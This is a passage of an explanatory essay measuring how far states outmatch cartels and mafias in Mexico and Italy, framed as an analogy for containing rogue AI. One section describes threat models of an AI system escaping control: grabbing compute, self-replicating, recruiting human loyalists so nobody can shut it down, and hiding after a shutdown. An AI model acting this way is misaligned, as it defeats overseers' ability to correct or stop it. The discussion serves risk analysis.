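# The capability gap between states and criminal organizations, and whether it would hold against rogue AI

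## What is being compared, and how to tell who is ahead

A national government usually has more money, more armed people, better intelligence and wider legal powers than any criminal organization on its territory. This difference is the capability gap. It has rarely been enough to eliminate organized crime. Sicily's Cosa Nostra has lasted more than a century, and in parts of many Latin American cities, the local gang settles disputes that would elsewhere go to a judge. Judging a government's position therefore requires asking how large the gap is and how much of its advantage the government uses against criminal organizations.

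Writers on artificial intelligence ask whether governments and companies with dependable AI could stay as far ahead of an AI system that escapes human control as most states are ahead of their mafias.

### States, mafias, cartels and gangs

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) describes a state as a set of institutions with their own staff, whose authority extends from a center across a marked territory where they alone have the right to make binding rules. These institutions include tax offices, courts, police and armies.

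A criminal organization is a lasting group that earns money from crime and uses force or bribery to protect that income. Legal definitions are much broader. Under the United Nations convention on transnational organized crime, in force since 2003, three people who act together for a time to commit one serious crime for gain count as an "organized criminal group". The group needs no hierarchy or fixed membership, according to *Definition in the Organized Crime Convention* (2018), a teaching text from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. In *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (2020), the criminologists Peter Reuter and Letizia Paoli complain that such official wording would cover "three men and a dog regularly selling cannabis". Their own definition requires a fairly large group with clear barriers to entry, an internal structure and its own rules.

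The classic mafias pass that test easily. Reuter and Paoli count five: the American and Sicilian Cosa Nostras, the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. Each has lasted at least a century and has had thousands of members for decades. Initiation rites and a sense of kinship bind members for life, and in principle members cannot refuse an order. Unlike ordinary smuggling businesses, mafias also have political ambitions. They claim authority over a local community, settle its disputes, sell personal security and share power, sometimes openly, with local officials.

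Drug cartels are large, rich trafficking groups, best known from Colombia and Mexico. They have attacked governments directly, as in 1989, when Colombian traffickers murdered Luis Carlos Galán, the leading presidential candidate. Yet Reuter and Paoli judge them fragile under heavy police pressure. The Colombian groups, and almost all the Mexican ones, have no firm line between members and outsiders and no formal chain of command. This is one reason to treat any figure for cartel membership with care.

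Street gangs are smaller and more local. The political scientist Benjamin Lessing, in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describes a range from street crews, who band together for identity and protection, to international cartels that exist for profit. Some groups move along this range, such as the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) of São Paulo, which began as a self-protection group among prisoners. It now partly controls drug markets and runs its own system of justice in parts of Brazil, and Reuter and Paoli think it could become an enduring mafia if it outlives its charismatic leader.

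### Why states are usually ahead

Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines the state by the means it uses, since states have pursued almost every imaginable end. A state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a given territory. Others may use force only as far as the state allows. A policeman can expect courts and other officials to back him, even against a cartel gunman with a better rifle. Weber's account of how rulers stay in power also bears directly on corruption. Rulers need a loyal staff, and in his view the decisive reason staff stay loyal is the fear of losing their pay and honor. Rulers also need control of the equipment. Officials in a modern state do not own the weapons, offices and funds they work with, much as factory workers do not own the machines, so an official who changes sides should in principle leave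 them behind.

Mann distinguished two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without negotiating with anyone. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. The Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but had difficulty reaching those who lived far away. A modern democracy has far less freedom to act on a ruler's whim, but it can tax wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and look up records on almost anyone. Infrastructural power is close to what political scientists often call state capacity, a state's ability to raise taxes, enforce law and carry out decisions across its territory.

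Mann found virtually no technique of that power that belongs to the state alone. Temple accountants in Mesopotamia used writing before traders and village priests did, and statistics spread from governments to corporations. The state's distinctive asset is a single center with authority over everyone inside its border. A cartel can buy radios, rifles and accountants as good as the government's, but it cannot make a whole country file tax returns.

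Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) explains how one armed group in each territory came to hold that position through an analogy to the protection racket, in which a strongman creates a danger and then charges people to be spared it. In early modern Europe, kings, pirates, bandits and lords with private armies all lived by violence, and lawful force was hard to distinguish from unlawful force. A lord who wanted to win wars needed men, food and money, and to collect them he had to disarm or buy off the rivals on his own land. This process created tax offices, courts and police, which made the next war easier to pay for. The Tudors disbanded the great lords' armed retainers and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu, chief minister of France, began to do the same in the 1620s. By the later eighteenth century, most European monarchs commanded permanent forces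 far larger than any other on their territory.

Tilly took the economics of this from the historian Frederic Lane, who argued that violence is cheaper to produce on a large scale and that competition between protectors raises its cost. In Lane's example, a prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes, spends 50 million on holding off enemies and keeping his subjects in line, and keeps the remaining 25 million as tribute. A small racketeer with higher costs cannot match that. Tilly based his account on western Europe, above all France after 1600, and warned against using it to predict the future of poorer countries. He also admitted that the essay offers hardly any evidence. The essay is best read as an informed sketch of how the gap opened in the countries where it is now widest.

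In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a successful robber would settle down. He started with the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who in the 1920s taxed his subjects heavily but also put down bandits. Most of those subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so nobody in his path has reason to produce much. A stationary bandit expects to rob the same people every year, so he gains more by taking only part of their income, stopping anyone else from robbing them, and providing order and other public goods that increase the income he taxes. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar spent raises that income by only three dollars.

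In the Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that real stationary bandits behave like this, and named Stalin and Mao, who make poor examples of profit-maximizers. Olson did allow for rulers with a vast appetite for armies and prestige, but rulers who destroy their own tax base are harder to fit into his theory. Cowen's objection, though, mainly concerns how well settled rulers govern. Even a brutal ruler collects taxes regularly, has good reason to crush competing thieves, and can spend this year's taxes on next year's soldiers. This accumulation puts most states ahead of most outlaws.

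In *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (2020), Lessing argues against treating a gang as a small state in the making. Tilly's lords fought one another before strong states existed, whereas today's gangs grow up inside states, in prisons and poor districts that the police can enter at will, though not always without violence. Few of these gangs want to replace the government. In *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* (2012), Lessing argues that cartels fight to change how the state treats them, while rebels fight to take territory.

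Many criminal groups practice criminal governance, which means they set and enforce rules for the residents of an area. In Medellín, hundreds of neighborhood gangs enforce property rights, tax shops and lend money. Lessing and his coauthors estimate that 79 million people live under some form of criminal governance, based on a 2020 survey of 18 Latin American countries in which 13 percent of respondents said local armed groups kept order or controlled robberies. The figure is rough, because some people may have answered for their whole municipality and others may have kept quiet out of fear. Even a much lower number would mean that a state can be far stronger than every gang in the country and still not be the authority on some streets.

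### Measuring the margin

The margin is the ratio of the enforcing side's resources to the outlaw side's, measured separately for each resource. A state may have a hundred times a cartel's money but only five times its armed people, and an average of the two would not be useful. For each resource there are three amounts to compare. Total strength is everything a side has, deployed strength is what it commits to the fight, and local strength is what it can bring to one place at one time.

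Suppose a country has 50,000 police and soldiers and faces a criminal organization with 5,000 armed members. The state leads ten to one in total strength. But it also has borders to guard and other crimes to investigate, so it assigns 6,000 people to fight this organization, which deploys 3,000 of its own. The state's lead in deployed forces is two to one. One town has 60 police officers, who work in three shifts of 20. One night the organization sends in 100 gunmen, who outnumber the officers on duty five to one for a few hours. The gunmen leave before a thousand soldiers arrive the next afternoon.

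The state cannot guard every town. If the country has 300 such towns, keeping 100 officers on duty in each around the clock would take 90,000 people, nearly twice as many as it has. It must either learn where the gunmen will go next or punish raids so severely that the organization stops ordering them. Mann noticed the same pattern in the history of armies. Troops can control everyday life only near where they are stationed. Over a much wider area they can punish open defiance, which secures outward obedience but little else.

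The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. A defender with ten times the attacker's money is ahead by only two to one if each dollar of attack takes five dollars to cancel, and is behind if it takes twenty.

### The six questions

The assessment starts with money, because money buys much of the rest. It compares how much each side takes in and how much of that it can spend against the other. It then compares how many people each side has, how well armed and trained they are, and how fast it can replace them. Finally, it compares what each side can find out about the other's members, plans and money. This information matters because a state gets little use from the size of its forces if it cannot tell gunmen from bystanders.

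The fourth question concerns legal powers, such as wiretaps, seizure of property and long prison sentences. One aim of these powers is incapacitation, the removal of members from a group by arrest and imprisonment. Another is deterrence, which depends heavily on how the state applies its force. In a conditional crackdown, the state cracks down harder on groups when they use violence and eases off when they do not. Lessing concluded from his work on Mexico, Colombia and Brazil that where corruption is widespread, a crackdown on all groups alike can give cartels more reason to fight back.

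The next factor is the loyalty of officials. A bribed commander can use the state's money, people and information to help the other side, so disloyalty can undo a lead in every other area. The last factor is who controls particular places, because that is where residents find out whose rules they have to follow. An assessor can compare money and people as ratios, but mostly has to judge legal powers and loyalty by results, such as whether convictions hold and whether raids find empty houses.

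### Rogue AI and the side that would oppose it

Rogue AI is an AI system acting against the wishes of those responsible for it and outside their control. This excludes a disobedient model that its operator can still switch off, and a model that a criminal deliberately uses as a tool. Journalists use the term more loosely. For example, *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026), an opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives, applies it to a series of incidents in which models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside computer systems or used them without permission.

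Aligned institutions are governments, companies and other bodies whose AI systems do what their operators intend. An institution can be aligned in this sense even if its operators are unwise or dishonest.

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, comes from chips, which require money and electricity. A rogue AI could try to rent compute, steal it or run secretly on someone else's. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses work by the AI evaluation group METR, points to one reason a model would seek more compute: training that rewards models for pursuing assigned problems very aggressively, by whatever means they find.

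A copy is one running instance of an AI model, and compute limits how many copies can run at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI could replicate itself on every computer it has access to and pool what all the copies learn. An AI could therefore add workers largely by getting more compute, whereas a cartel has to recruit and pay people. If aligned institutions had a thousand times a rogue system's compute and ran models of similar size, they could run about a thousand copies for each copy the rogue system ran.

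Like a criminal organization, a rogue AI would be small, hidden and without legal standing, and would face an opponent that holds most of the resources. Both grow by finding money, helpers and places the larger side does not watch. Said (2023), in *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, draws the parallel with Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the Mexican cartel boss. Said fears that a powerful AI could build up human loyalists and clones of itself until nobody could safely shut it down, and asks why anyone should run such a system under weaker security than Guzmán's Mexican prison. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, a participant in a Washington scenario exercise describes a similar case. The players shut down the AI worldwide, but took months to do it thoroughly, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. They largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver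 everyone else. Their judgment at the end of a game is evidence of what informed people fear, but much weaker evidence of what would happen.

The comparison is weak in two places. First, cartel bosses as a group are no smarter than the prosecutors who pursue them, while a rogue AI might be far more capable than any human. The comparison therefore better fits the narrower case of a rogue AI facing aligned AI of similar intelligence, where the outcome depends largely on whether the larger side can use any strategy the smaller one finds (the strategy-stealing assumption). Second, most criminal organizations live off an economy that the state keeps running, and they would rather bribe the government than replace it. States have kept their lead against opponents who seldom tried to take it from them, but a rogue AI might try.

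## Comparing money

Governments publish their budgets, but cartels keep their accounts secret. Researchers therefore have to infer criminal income from things that are easier to observe, such as what users consume, what police seize or what victims admit to paying.

### How researchers estimate criminal income

Demand-based estimates of trafficking income start with drug users. In *Reducing Drug Trafficking Revenues and Violence in Mexico*, a 2010 study for the research organization RAND, Kilmer, Caulkins and colleagues assumed that Americans spent $30 billion a year on cocaine. At $145 per pure gram, that would buy 207 tonnes of pure cocaine. Cocaine near the Mexican border was about 82 percent pure, so roughly 252 tonnes came in. At the border wholesale price of $17,000 a kilogram, this was worth $4.3 billion, and if Mexican groups carried 80 percent of it, they took in $3.4 billion. Counting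 the full $30 billion as cartel income would overstate that income nearly ninefold.

This method is weakest at counting the small number of people who use the most. In one breakdown of marijuana use that RAND examined, 4 percent of users smoked two-thirds of the drug. If the true share of such users were 2 percent, total consumption would be a third lower, and if it were 6 percent, a third higher. Household surveys miss many heavy users, because they are in prison, in treatment or without a stable home.

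To estimate drug revenue from supply, analysts take the amount grown, subtract seizures and local use, and multiply the rest by the border price. This can give absurd results. An official figure of 21,500 tonnes for Mexico's 2008 marijuana harvest implied that each of 15 million regular American users smoked about 1.2 kilograms a year, or one joint every two waking hours. Some analysts instead divide seizures by the share of shipments they think police catch, such as 10 percent. If the true share is 5 percent, the real trade is twice as large as the estimate. The share also varies by border crossing and by drug, since marijuana is bulkier than heroin.

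Extortion income is hard to estimate because there are no shipments to weigh. Researchers can ask business owners whether they pay and how much, then extrapolate, but victims have good reason to keep quiet. RAND's researchers thought extortion could become a very large source of income for Mexican groups but judged its scale impossible to estimate.

### Why published totals run high

A classic lesson in checking such figures is Max Singer's 1971 essay, which the statistician Edward Tufte reprinted in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (2006). Singer found that a common estimate of theft by heroin addicts in New York City, $2 billion to $5 billion a year, was about ten times too high. Officials and researchers had assumed that 100,000 addicts each needed $30 a day, or $1.1 billion a year in total, and that dealers in stolen goods paid them only a quarter of what the goods were worth. Singer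 instead estimated how much was stolen in the city by anyone. Shops sold $15 billion of goods a year and lost perhaps 1 percent to shoplifters, and half a million burglaries at $200 each added $100 million. With muggings included, all such theft came to about $300 million. Singer also described how the staff of a Senate committee in the 1950s arrived at $20 billion for illegal gambling by choosing a number between one source's $12 billion and another's $30 billion.

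Peter Reuter argued in *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1984) that such figures last because many people have an interest in a high number, almost nobody has an interest in an accurate one, and few scholars check the figures. He thought the most important reason was that the numbers have little effect on policy, so errors harm nobody.

Calderoni (2014), in *Mythical numbers and the proceeds of organized crime*, traced two Italian figures and came to doubt that last point. Newspapers and officials often reported that the mafias took in €150 billion a year and credited the number to the Bank of Italy. It derived from academic studies that used the demand for cash to estimate the whole criminal economy, including crimes with no mafia involvement. A deputy governor of the bank told parliament's Antimafia Commission to treat such estimates with extreme caution, but the commission still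 called €150 billion the mafias' turnover. The European Commission then used the figure to support a new law on confiscation. The other figure, €138 billion, came from SOS Impresa, an association of businesses opposed to extortion, which did not explain its method. It included €65 billion from drugs, far more than the UN's $36 billion estimate for the entire European cocaine market. During the 2013 election campaign, some Italian parties proposed to repair the economy with confiscated mafia money. This would have raised very little because the estimates were ten times too high.

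Inflated figures also distort any judgment about who is ahead. An assessor who believes them will conclude that the mafias can outspend the police.

### The better estimates

Calderoni's own estimate builds on work that Transcrime, a crime research center in Milan, did for the Italian interior ministry. He added up nine criminal markets to get a total of about €22.9 billion a year. For each market he set a minimum and maximum share that mafias could plausibly control, such as 40 to 80 percent for cocaine and 100 percent for extortion. He then reduced those shares in regions where mafias were weak, using an index of murders, arrests, confiscations and similar evidence. The result was €8.4 billion to €13 billion, with a midpoint of about €10.7 billion, or 0.7 percent of Italy's gross domestic product (GDP). Extortion made up 49 percent of the estimate, loan sharking 20 percent and drugs 11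 percent.

Calderoni admitted that the market shares may look like informed guesswork. He assigned all extortion to the mafias, which raises the extortion estimate, but he left out rigged public contracts and match fixing for lack of data, which may make the total too low. Even if the total is wrong by half, it is still a small fraction of €150 billion.

RAND's estimate for Mexico is now mainly of historical interest. It put export income from cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine at $5.1 billion and income from marijuana at about $1.5 billion. American government reports had put the combined drug proceeds of Mexican and Colombian groups at $18 billion to $39 billion. RAND's figures leave out whatever Mexican groups earned inside the United States beyond the wholesale markets near the border.

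The newer official estimate, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), is that drug exports from Mexico to the United States bring in $12.1 billion a year, with a range of $8 billion to $17 billion (*Crime-related illicit financial flows*, 2023). This is about what Mexico earned from farm exports in the same years. Heroin accounted for $4.8 billion, cocaine for $4.5 billion and methamphetamine for $2.8 billion. The total is more than double RAND's for the same three drugs. Some of the difference may reflect real growth, and some must come from differences in method.

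The UN estimate covers 2015 to 2018, and no later one has replaced it. The July 2026 UN data release, as recorded in Our World in Data's *Total value of inward illicit financial flows*, still ends in 2018 for Mexico. Fentanyl has since displaced much of the heroin on American streets, so the largest item in the sum is probably the most out of date. Better estimates may be coming. UNODC-INEGI Center of Excellence's *Mexico Promotes Regional Leadership* (2026) describes new UN guidelines that draw on pilot estimates for fentanyl, migrant smuggling and other markets.

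Other estimates are higher. The International Narcotics Control Board, a UN body, reported that "it is believed" Mexican cartels launder about $25 billion a year, according to Vallarta Daily, a Mexican news site. That wording doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Global Financial Integrity (2020), a research group in Washington, estimated that drug money flows affecting the United States, Mexico and Colombia total between $42 billion and $122 billion. That range is too wide to show whether the state or criminal organizations have more money in any one country.

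### From revenue to money for force

Comparing a state's security budget with a cartel's revenue makes the cartel look much richer than it is. The security budget is only the part of the state's income set aside for police, soldiers and prosecutors, whereas the cartel's revenue has to cover the cost of its drugs and drivers as well.

A trafficking group can spend on force only what remains of its revenue after its other costs and its bosses' profits. According to UNODC figures, traffickers in Mexico paid about $338 million a year abroad for cocaine that brought in $4.5 billion, so the goods cost them 7.5 percent of revenue. No comparable figures exist for wages, laundering and bribes, and the shares used here are assumptions. If goods take 10 percent of revenue, the wages of growers, chemists and drivers 20 percent, laundering 10 percent and bribes 10 percent, half is left. If the bosses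 keep half of that, a quarter of revenue is available for gunmen, weapons and vehicles.

Laundering may cost less than that. *Cleaning mafia cash* (Nazzari and Riccardi, 2024) found that Italian offenders mostly use one simple method at a time, keep the money in or near Italy, and put it into buildings and vehicles.

RAND's researchers thought that total revenue, rather than profit, plausibly drives trafficking violence and corruption. This is a reasonable objection to subtracting the cartels' expenses, because bribes are an expense that cartels also use against the state. In the sums below, adding bribes back would raise the money cartels have to fight with from 25 to 35 percent of revenue and reduce the state's lead by somewhat more than a quarter.

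### Mexico

The state's figures come from the federal budget, as reported in El Economista's *En 2027 darían casi 8,000 millones más a Guardia Nacional* (2026). For 2026, Congress approved 60.1 billion pesos for the security ministry, 20.2 billion for federal prosecutors and 170.8 billion for the defense ministry, which runs the army. These total 251 billion pesos, or about $14 billion at a round rate of 18 pesos to the dollar. Without the army, the total is $4.5 billion. Neither total includes the navy or the state and city police.

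Only some of this money goes toward fighting cartels. *Reducing Cartel Violence* (Prieto-Curiel, Grass and colleagues, 2025) assumes a share of 80 percent in its model of Mexican security policy, which would be $11.2 billion of the $14 billion. On the cartels' side, a quarter of UNODC's $12.1 billion is about $3 billion. The state would then have 3.7 times as much money as the cartels.

The range around that figure is very wide. If the cartels earn only $8 billion and spend a quarter of it on force, the state's whole $14 billion outweighs their $2 billion by 7 to 1. The high estimate uses the unexplained $25 billion, which could stand in for the income UNODC's drug total omits, such as fuel theft and extortion. If the bosses spend nothing on themselves, so that half of this income goes to force, the cartels have $12.5 billion. That is nearly three times the combined budgets of the security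 ministry and the prosecutors, but roughly equal to the state's total when the army is included.

That last case is extreme, mainly because it leaves out the soldiers who do much of the fighting. All three cases also treat the cartels as one opponent, although the cartels spend part of their money fighting each other. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that the state spends $1.11 billion a year against each of the two largest cartels, Jalisco and Sinaloa. They divided a smaller security budget of $9.88 billion in proportion to cartel size, which gives each of these two about a seventh of the cartel share. A seventh of UNODC's $12.1 billion is $1.7 billion, and a quarter of that is $430 million, so the state outspends each of the two by about 2.6 to 1.

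### Italy

For Italy, the criminal figures are firmer than the state figures. Calderoni's figures describe the years around 2010, when Italy's GDP was about €1.5 trillion. If the state spent 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP on police, courts, prisons and firefighters, a usual range for a large European country, its spending was between €22.5 billion and €30 billion. This estimate stands in for a published anti-mafia budget.

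Extortion has almost no cost of goods, so Italian mafias may keep more of each euro than traffickers do. If their revenue is €13 billion and half goes to force, they spend €6.5 billion on it, and the state outspends them 3.5 to 1. If their revenue is €8.4 billion and a quarter goes to force, they spend €2.1 billion, and the ratio is 14 to 1.

| Case | State spending | Criminal income | Share left for force | Money for force | State's lead |
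|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, worst for the state | $4.5 billion | $25 billion | 50% | $12.5 billion | 0.4 to 1 |
| Mexico, middle | $11.2 billion | $12.1 billion | 25% | $3.0 billion | 3.7 to 1 |
| Mexico, best for the state | $14 billion | $8 billion | 25% | $2.0 billion | 7 to 1 |
| Italy, worst for the state | €22.5 billion | €13 billion | 50% | €6.5 billion | 3.5 to 1 |
| Italy, best for the state | €30 billion | €8.4 billion | 25% | €2.1 billion | 14 to 1 |
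| Italy, with the press figure | €30 billion | €150 billion | 25% | €37.5 billion | 0.8 to 1 |

The bottom row is a check of the kind Singer recommended. If the press figure were right, the mafias could have spent more on violence than the state spent on all its police, judges, prison guards and firefighters, but there was no sign of this in Italy in 2010.

But most Italian police work has nothing to do with the mafias. If a fifth of the money went toward fighting them, the state would deploy between about 0.7 and 2.9 times as much money as the mafias do. The mafias are also concentrated in certain regions, which national averages don't show. Their revenue equals nearly 3 percent of the regional economy in Calabria and Campania, about four times the national share.

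Singer thought a good estimate was one that could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion. Italy's total lead passes this test, but its lead in deployed money and Mexico's total lead do not. The numbers for Mexico are too weak to show either that it far outspends its cartels or that they outspend it.

### Why the state can keep paying

A state's income is also more secure than a cartel's. Taxes are compulsory and come from the whole economy, so a factory in Monterrey pays them whether or not the army is succeeding in Sinaloa. A cartel earns its income through the same operations that the police are trying to disrupt, so losing a route or port directly reduces its revenue. As Olson's account of the stationary bandit suggests, a ruler who taxes regularly can plan years ahead.

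Borrowing widens this difference. Lenders buy a government's bonds because they expect it to keep collecting taxes, so the government can spend future income on a present emergency. No court will enforce a loan to a cartel, so its creditors must rely on trust or threats. However, a government with heavy debts may have to cut police budgets when interest rates rise.

These advantages also let a state spend at a loss. Between 2015 and 2024, the United States spent nearly $13 billion fighting drugs abroad, according to Fortune (2026). Yet Colombian coca cultivation boomed, and cocaine became cheaper in the United States. A business with that record would have closed, and a cartel that failed to pay its gunmen for a few months would probably lose them to a rival, but the American government could continue. This ability keeps a state in the contest, though it can also prolong a failing policy.

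A state can add money quickly through its budget, which no cartel can do on the same scale. Mexico's proposed budget for 2027 would give the three ministries a total of about 20 billion pesos more than in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. That is roughly $1.1 billion, about what Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assign to fighting the Jalisco cartel for a year.

### What a small criminal budget can buy

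The usual reply is that criminals need much less money because they choose where to spend it. They can bribe a few officials or ambush one patrol, while the state has to protect every official and patrol. Suppose a cartel spends $30 million a year on bribes, 1 percent of the $3 billion in the middle case for Mexico. It could pay 1,000 officials $30,000 each. If the state responded by raising the pay of 100,000 officers by $3,000 each, it would spend $300 million, or ten dollars for each dollar of bribes. A state with a 3.7 to 1 lead in money would be at a disadvantage wherever it had to spend at that ratio.

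The drug trade gives traffickers a similar advantage. By RAND's figures, a kilogram of cocaine cost about $2,000 in Colombia, $10,000 in Mexico, $14,000 to $18,000 on entering the United States, and the equivalent of $100,000 or more when sold as crack in small doses. When a navy seizes a tonne at sea, officials may announce a loss of $100 million, but the traffickers can replace the cocaine for about $2 million, plus the cost of the boat and crew. If the patrol cost more than that, the state spent more than it destroyed. This is one reason Schlenker (2026), in a policy note for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, judges that strikes on drug boats barely reduce cartel profits. Schlenker adds that such strikes push the groups into other sources of income, and that bombing laboratories can make the trade more profitable by raising the risk premium.

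Yet this reply is weaker than it seems, because a cartel cannot spend all of its $3 billion as productively as the first $30 million. Only so many officials control a port or know the date of a raid. Beyond them, each extra bribe buys less and adds another person who might talk. The state can also achieve a lot for little money, since one paid informer can expose a boss whom a thousand soldiers could not find. What a budget achieves depends heavily on how the state uses it. *Triplica la GN efectividad pese a reducción de presupuesto* (Hernández, 2026) reports that the budget of Mexico's National Guard, a federal force, fell by more than 5.5 billion pesos in real terms in 2025, yet the number of people it handed over to the authorities rose from 9,777 to 23,206. These handovers measure activity rather than damage to any cartel, but they show that output can rise while the budget falls.

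Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated the cost of shrinking the two largest cartels. In their model, each extra dollar of enforcement removes fewer members than the one before, and both cartels keep growing at today's spending. Moving all the social spending meant to deter recruits into enforcement would more than double arrests and killings of members, but recruitment would rise by 26 percent. With no limit on the budget, the best plan raises security spending to about 7 times its present level at once and to 16 times within a decade, alongside much larger cash payments to people whom the cartels might recruit. The payments could be cut back after about 14 years, once the cartels had become smaller. Sixteen times present security spending on the two cartels is about $35 billion a year, two and a half times what the three ministries receive now. The result depends on the assumed rate at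 which enforcement loses its effect, which nobody has measured well. If it is roughly right, Mexico has enough money to keep fighting the cartels indefinitely but would need several times more to defeat them.

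## Comparing people and armed force

Much of the money on both sides pays for people. Mexico publishes how many soldiers and federal police it employs, but nobody has a list of cartel members, so researchers have to infer their number from how many people cartels lose.

### Estimating cartel membership

Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing Cartel Recruitment Is the Only Way to Lower Violence in Mexico*, used official figures for killings, missing people and imprisonments between 2012 and 2022. They assumed that about 50,000 cartel members were killed or went missing over the decade (10 percent of all people killed or missing) and that about 55,000 were sent to prison (5 percent of all people imprisoned). They then searched for the starting membership, recruitment rate and other values that best reproduced these losses. The best fit was 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000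 in 2022, which would make the cartels together Mexico's fifth-largest employer.

That version follows 150 cartels separately, with alliances and rivalries that researchers had compiled from newspapers and crime blogs. Prieto-Curiel (2025), in *Why Locking Up Cartel Members Does not Work*, merged them into one equation:

dA/dt = ρA − ηA − θA − ωA²

Here A is the number of active members, and dA/dt is how fast that number changes.

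- ρA is recruitment, which rises in step with membership. With 175,000 members and about 19,300 recruits a year, ρ is 0.11, or one recruit a year for every nine members.
- ηA is incapacitation. The state removes about 6,000 members a year, so η is 0.034, or one member in 29.
- θA is the loss from fighting between cartels. At about 7,000 a year, θ is 0.04, or one member in 25.
- ωA² covers people who drop out or retire. Because it depends on the square of the membership, a cartel population twice as large loses four times as many people this way, which prevents endless growth.

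Prieto-Curiel counts the 7,000 as killings alone in one passage and as killings, disappearances and retirements together in another. Either way, 19,300 recruits minus 13,000 losses leaves growth of about 6,300 members a year. If nothing else changed, the state would have to incapacitate 12,300 people a year instead of 6,000 to stop that growth through arrests.

Imprisoning more cartel members would make prison space a problem. Members serve 8.7 years on average, so imprisoning 6,000 a year fills about 52,000 places, in line with Prieto-Curiel's estimate of the number of cartel members now in prison. Doubling the intake would eventually fill 55,000 more places, equal to a quarter of Mexico's male prison population of 221,000.

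In the 2023 simulation, even doubling incapacitation does not quite stop cartels from growing. They still grow by 6 percent between 2022 and 2027, compared with 26 percent on existing trends. The paper's figures are for 2021, when cartels lost 6,500 people to conflict and 5,700 to incapacitation. If incapacitation doubled, they would still gain a net 1,400 people a year.

The two versions also model arrests differently. Arrests rise with membership in the 2025 equation, but the 2023 version caps them at about 110 a week regardless of membership. At that rate, the state would remove 5,700 people a year, which is 3.3 percent of a population of 175,000 but 11 percent of a population of 52,000. Removing 11 percent would be enough to offset recruitment at its present rate even if no member killed another. A police force that can only slow a large organization might therefore eliminate a small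 one, provided that the small one's members are as easy to find. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues also calculated that if a cartel recruits at a rate 10 percent above the minimum it needs to survive, the state must raise arrests by more than 21 percent to dismantle it.

### How far to trust the estimate

The published range for membership in 2022 is 160,000 to 185,000. The researchers obtained it by varying the assumed number of dead and imprisoned members by 10,000 in each direction, so it leaves out most of the ways the model could be wrong. The later paper puts membership in 2025 at 183,000, but adding 6,300 a year to the 2022 figure would give about 194,000. Differences of 10,000 between estimates therefore mean little.

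The number of members lost each year is also a weak guide to total membership. Police could arrest 6,000 members a year if there were 175,000 members with a 3.4 percent risk of arrest each, or 60,000 with a 10 percent risk. The trend in killings is the main evidence the model uses to distinguish such cases.

In the Los Angeles Times' *How many people work for the Mexican drug cartels?* (2023), Prieto-Curiel called the assumed shares an "educated guess". Benjamin Smith, a historian of the Mexican drug trade, objected that few murderers in Mexico go to prison, which makes prison figures a poor basis for the estimate. He also pointed out that the estimate omits the police, soldiers and politicians on cartel payrolls. But it includes occasional workers, such as peasants who grow opium poppies, so 175,000 is far more than the number of gunmen. President López Obrador rejected the study without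 offering conclusive evidence against it, Mexico News Daily reported.

The model assigns 17.9 percent of members to the Jalisco cartel and 8.9 percent to Sinaloa, about 47,000 people together. That is close to one outside figure. In 2023, the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration told Congress that the two cartels had almost 45,000 members, associates, facilitators and brokers. However, her figure covered more than 100 countries and the model covers only Mexico, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

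Three American experts made a different criticism in a commentary published with the study in *Science*. They wrote that cartels adapt and could raise wages if recruits became scarce. The pay figures support this. Small Wars Journal's *The Math Behind Cartel Recruitment in Mexico* (2026) reports that records allegedly found among the Jalisco leader's belongings list pay as low as $140 a week, which is still at least 50 percent above the minimum wage. Doubling that pay for a full year's recruits would cost about $140 million, or 1 percent of what UNODC estimates Mexican traffickers earn from drug exports. A government job program would have to compete with the higher wages.

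### What prison takes away

Prieto-Curiel's 2025 paper also estimates how much cartel activity prison prevents. For each recruit, he counted the years between joining and a natural death, about 42 on average, and called the total "cartel potential". For the 15,000 to 16,000 recruits born in 1990, the total is 670,000 years. They spend 46 percent of those years active in a cartel. Killings remove 33 percent, retirement 12 percent and prison only 9 percent.

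Prison's share is small because the state catches only about a third of recruits, on average 9.7 years after they join. Averaged over all recruits, time in prison is 3.8 years each, or 9 percent of 42 years.

Doubling every prison sentence would lower the active share from 46 to 41 percent. If every released member instead left the cartel for good, the share would fall to 36 percent, and prison followed by rehabilitation would prevent 29 percent of potential years, up from 9. But no known program persuades everyone to quit. If the effect is proportional, half of released members would have to leave for good to match the doubled sentences.

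The assumptions behind this comparison bias it in both directions. Prieto-Curiel assumes that all released members now return to their cartel, which gives rehabilitation the largest possible benefit, and that longer sentences deter nobody. He also assumes that members do nothing for the cartel while in prison. Some run operations from their cells, so even 9 percent may be too high.

The 2023 paper favors reducing recruitment. Halving it would mean 11 percent fewer members and 25 percent fewer deaths by 2027. But this is a larger change than doubling arrests, because it would keep about 9,700 people a year out of the cartels, while doubling arrests would remove another 5,700 a year. Nobody knows what either policy would cost, so the paper's title overstates the case by calling reduced recruitment the only way to lower violence.

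### Mexico's forces on paper and in the field

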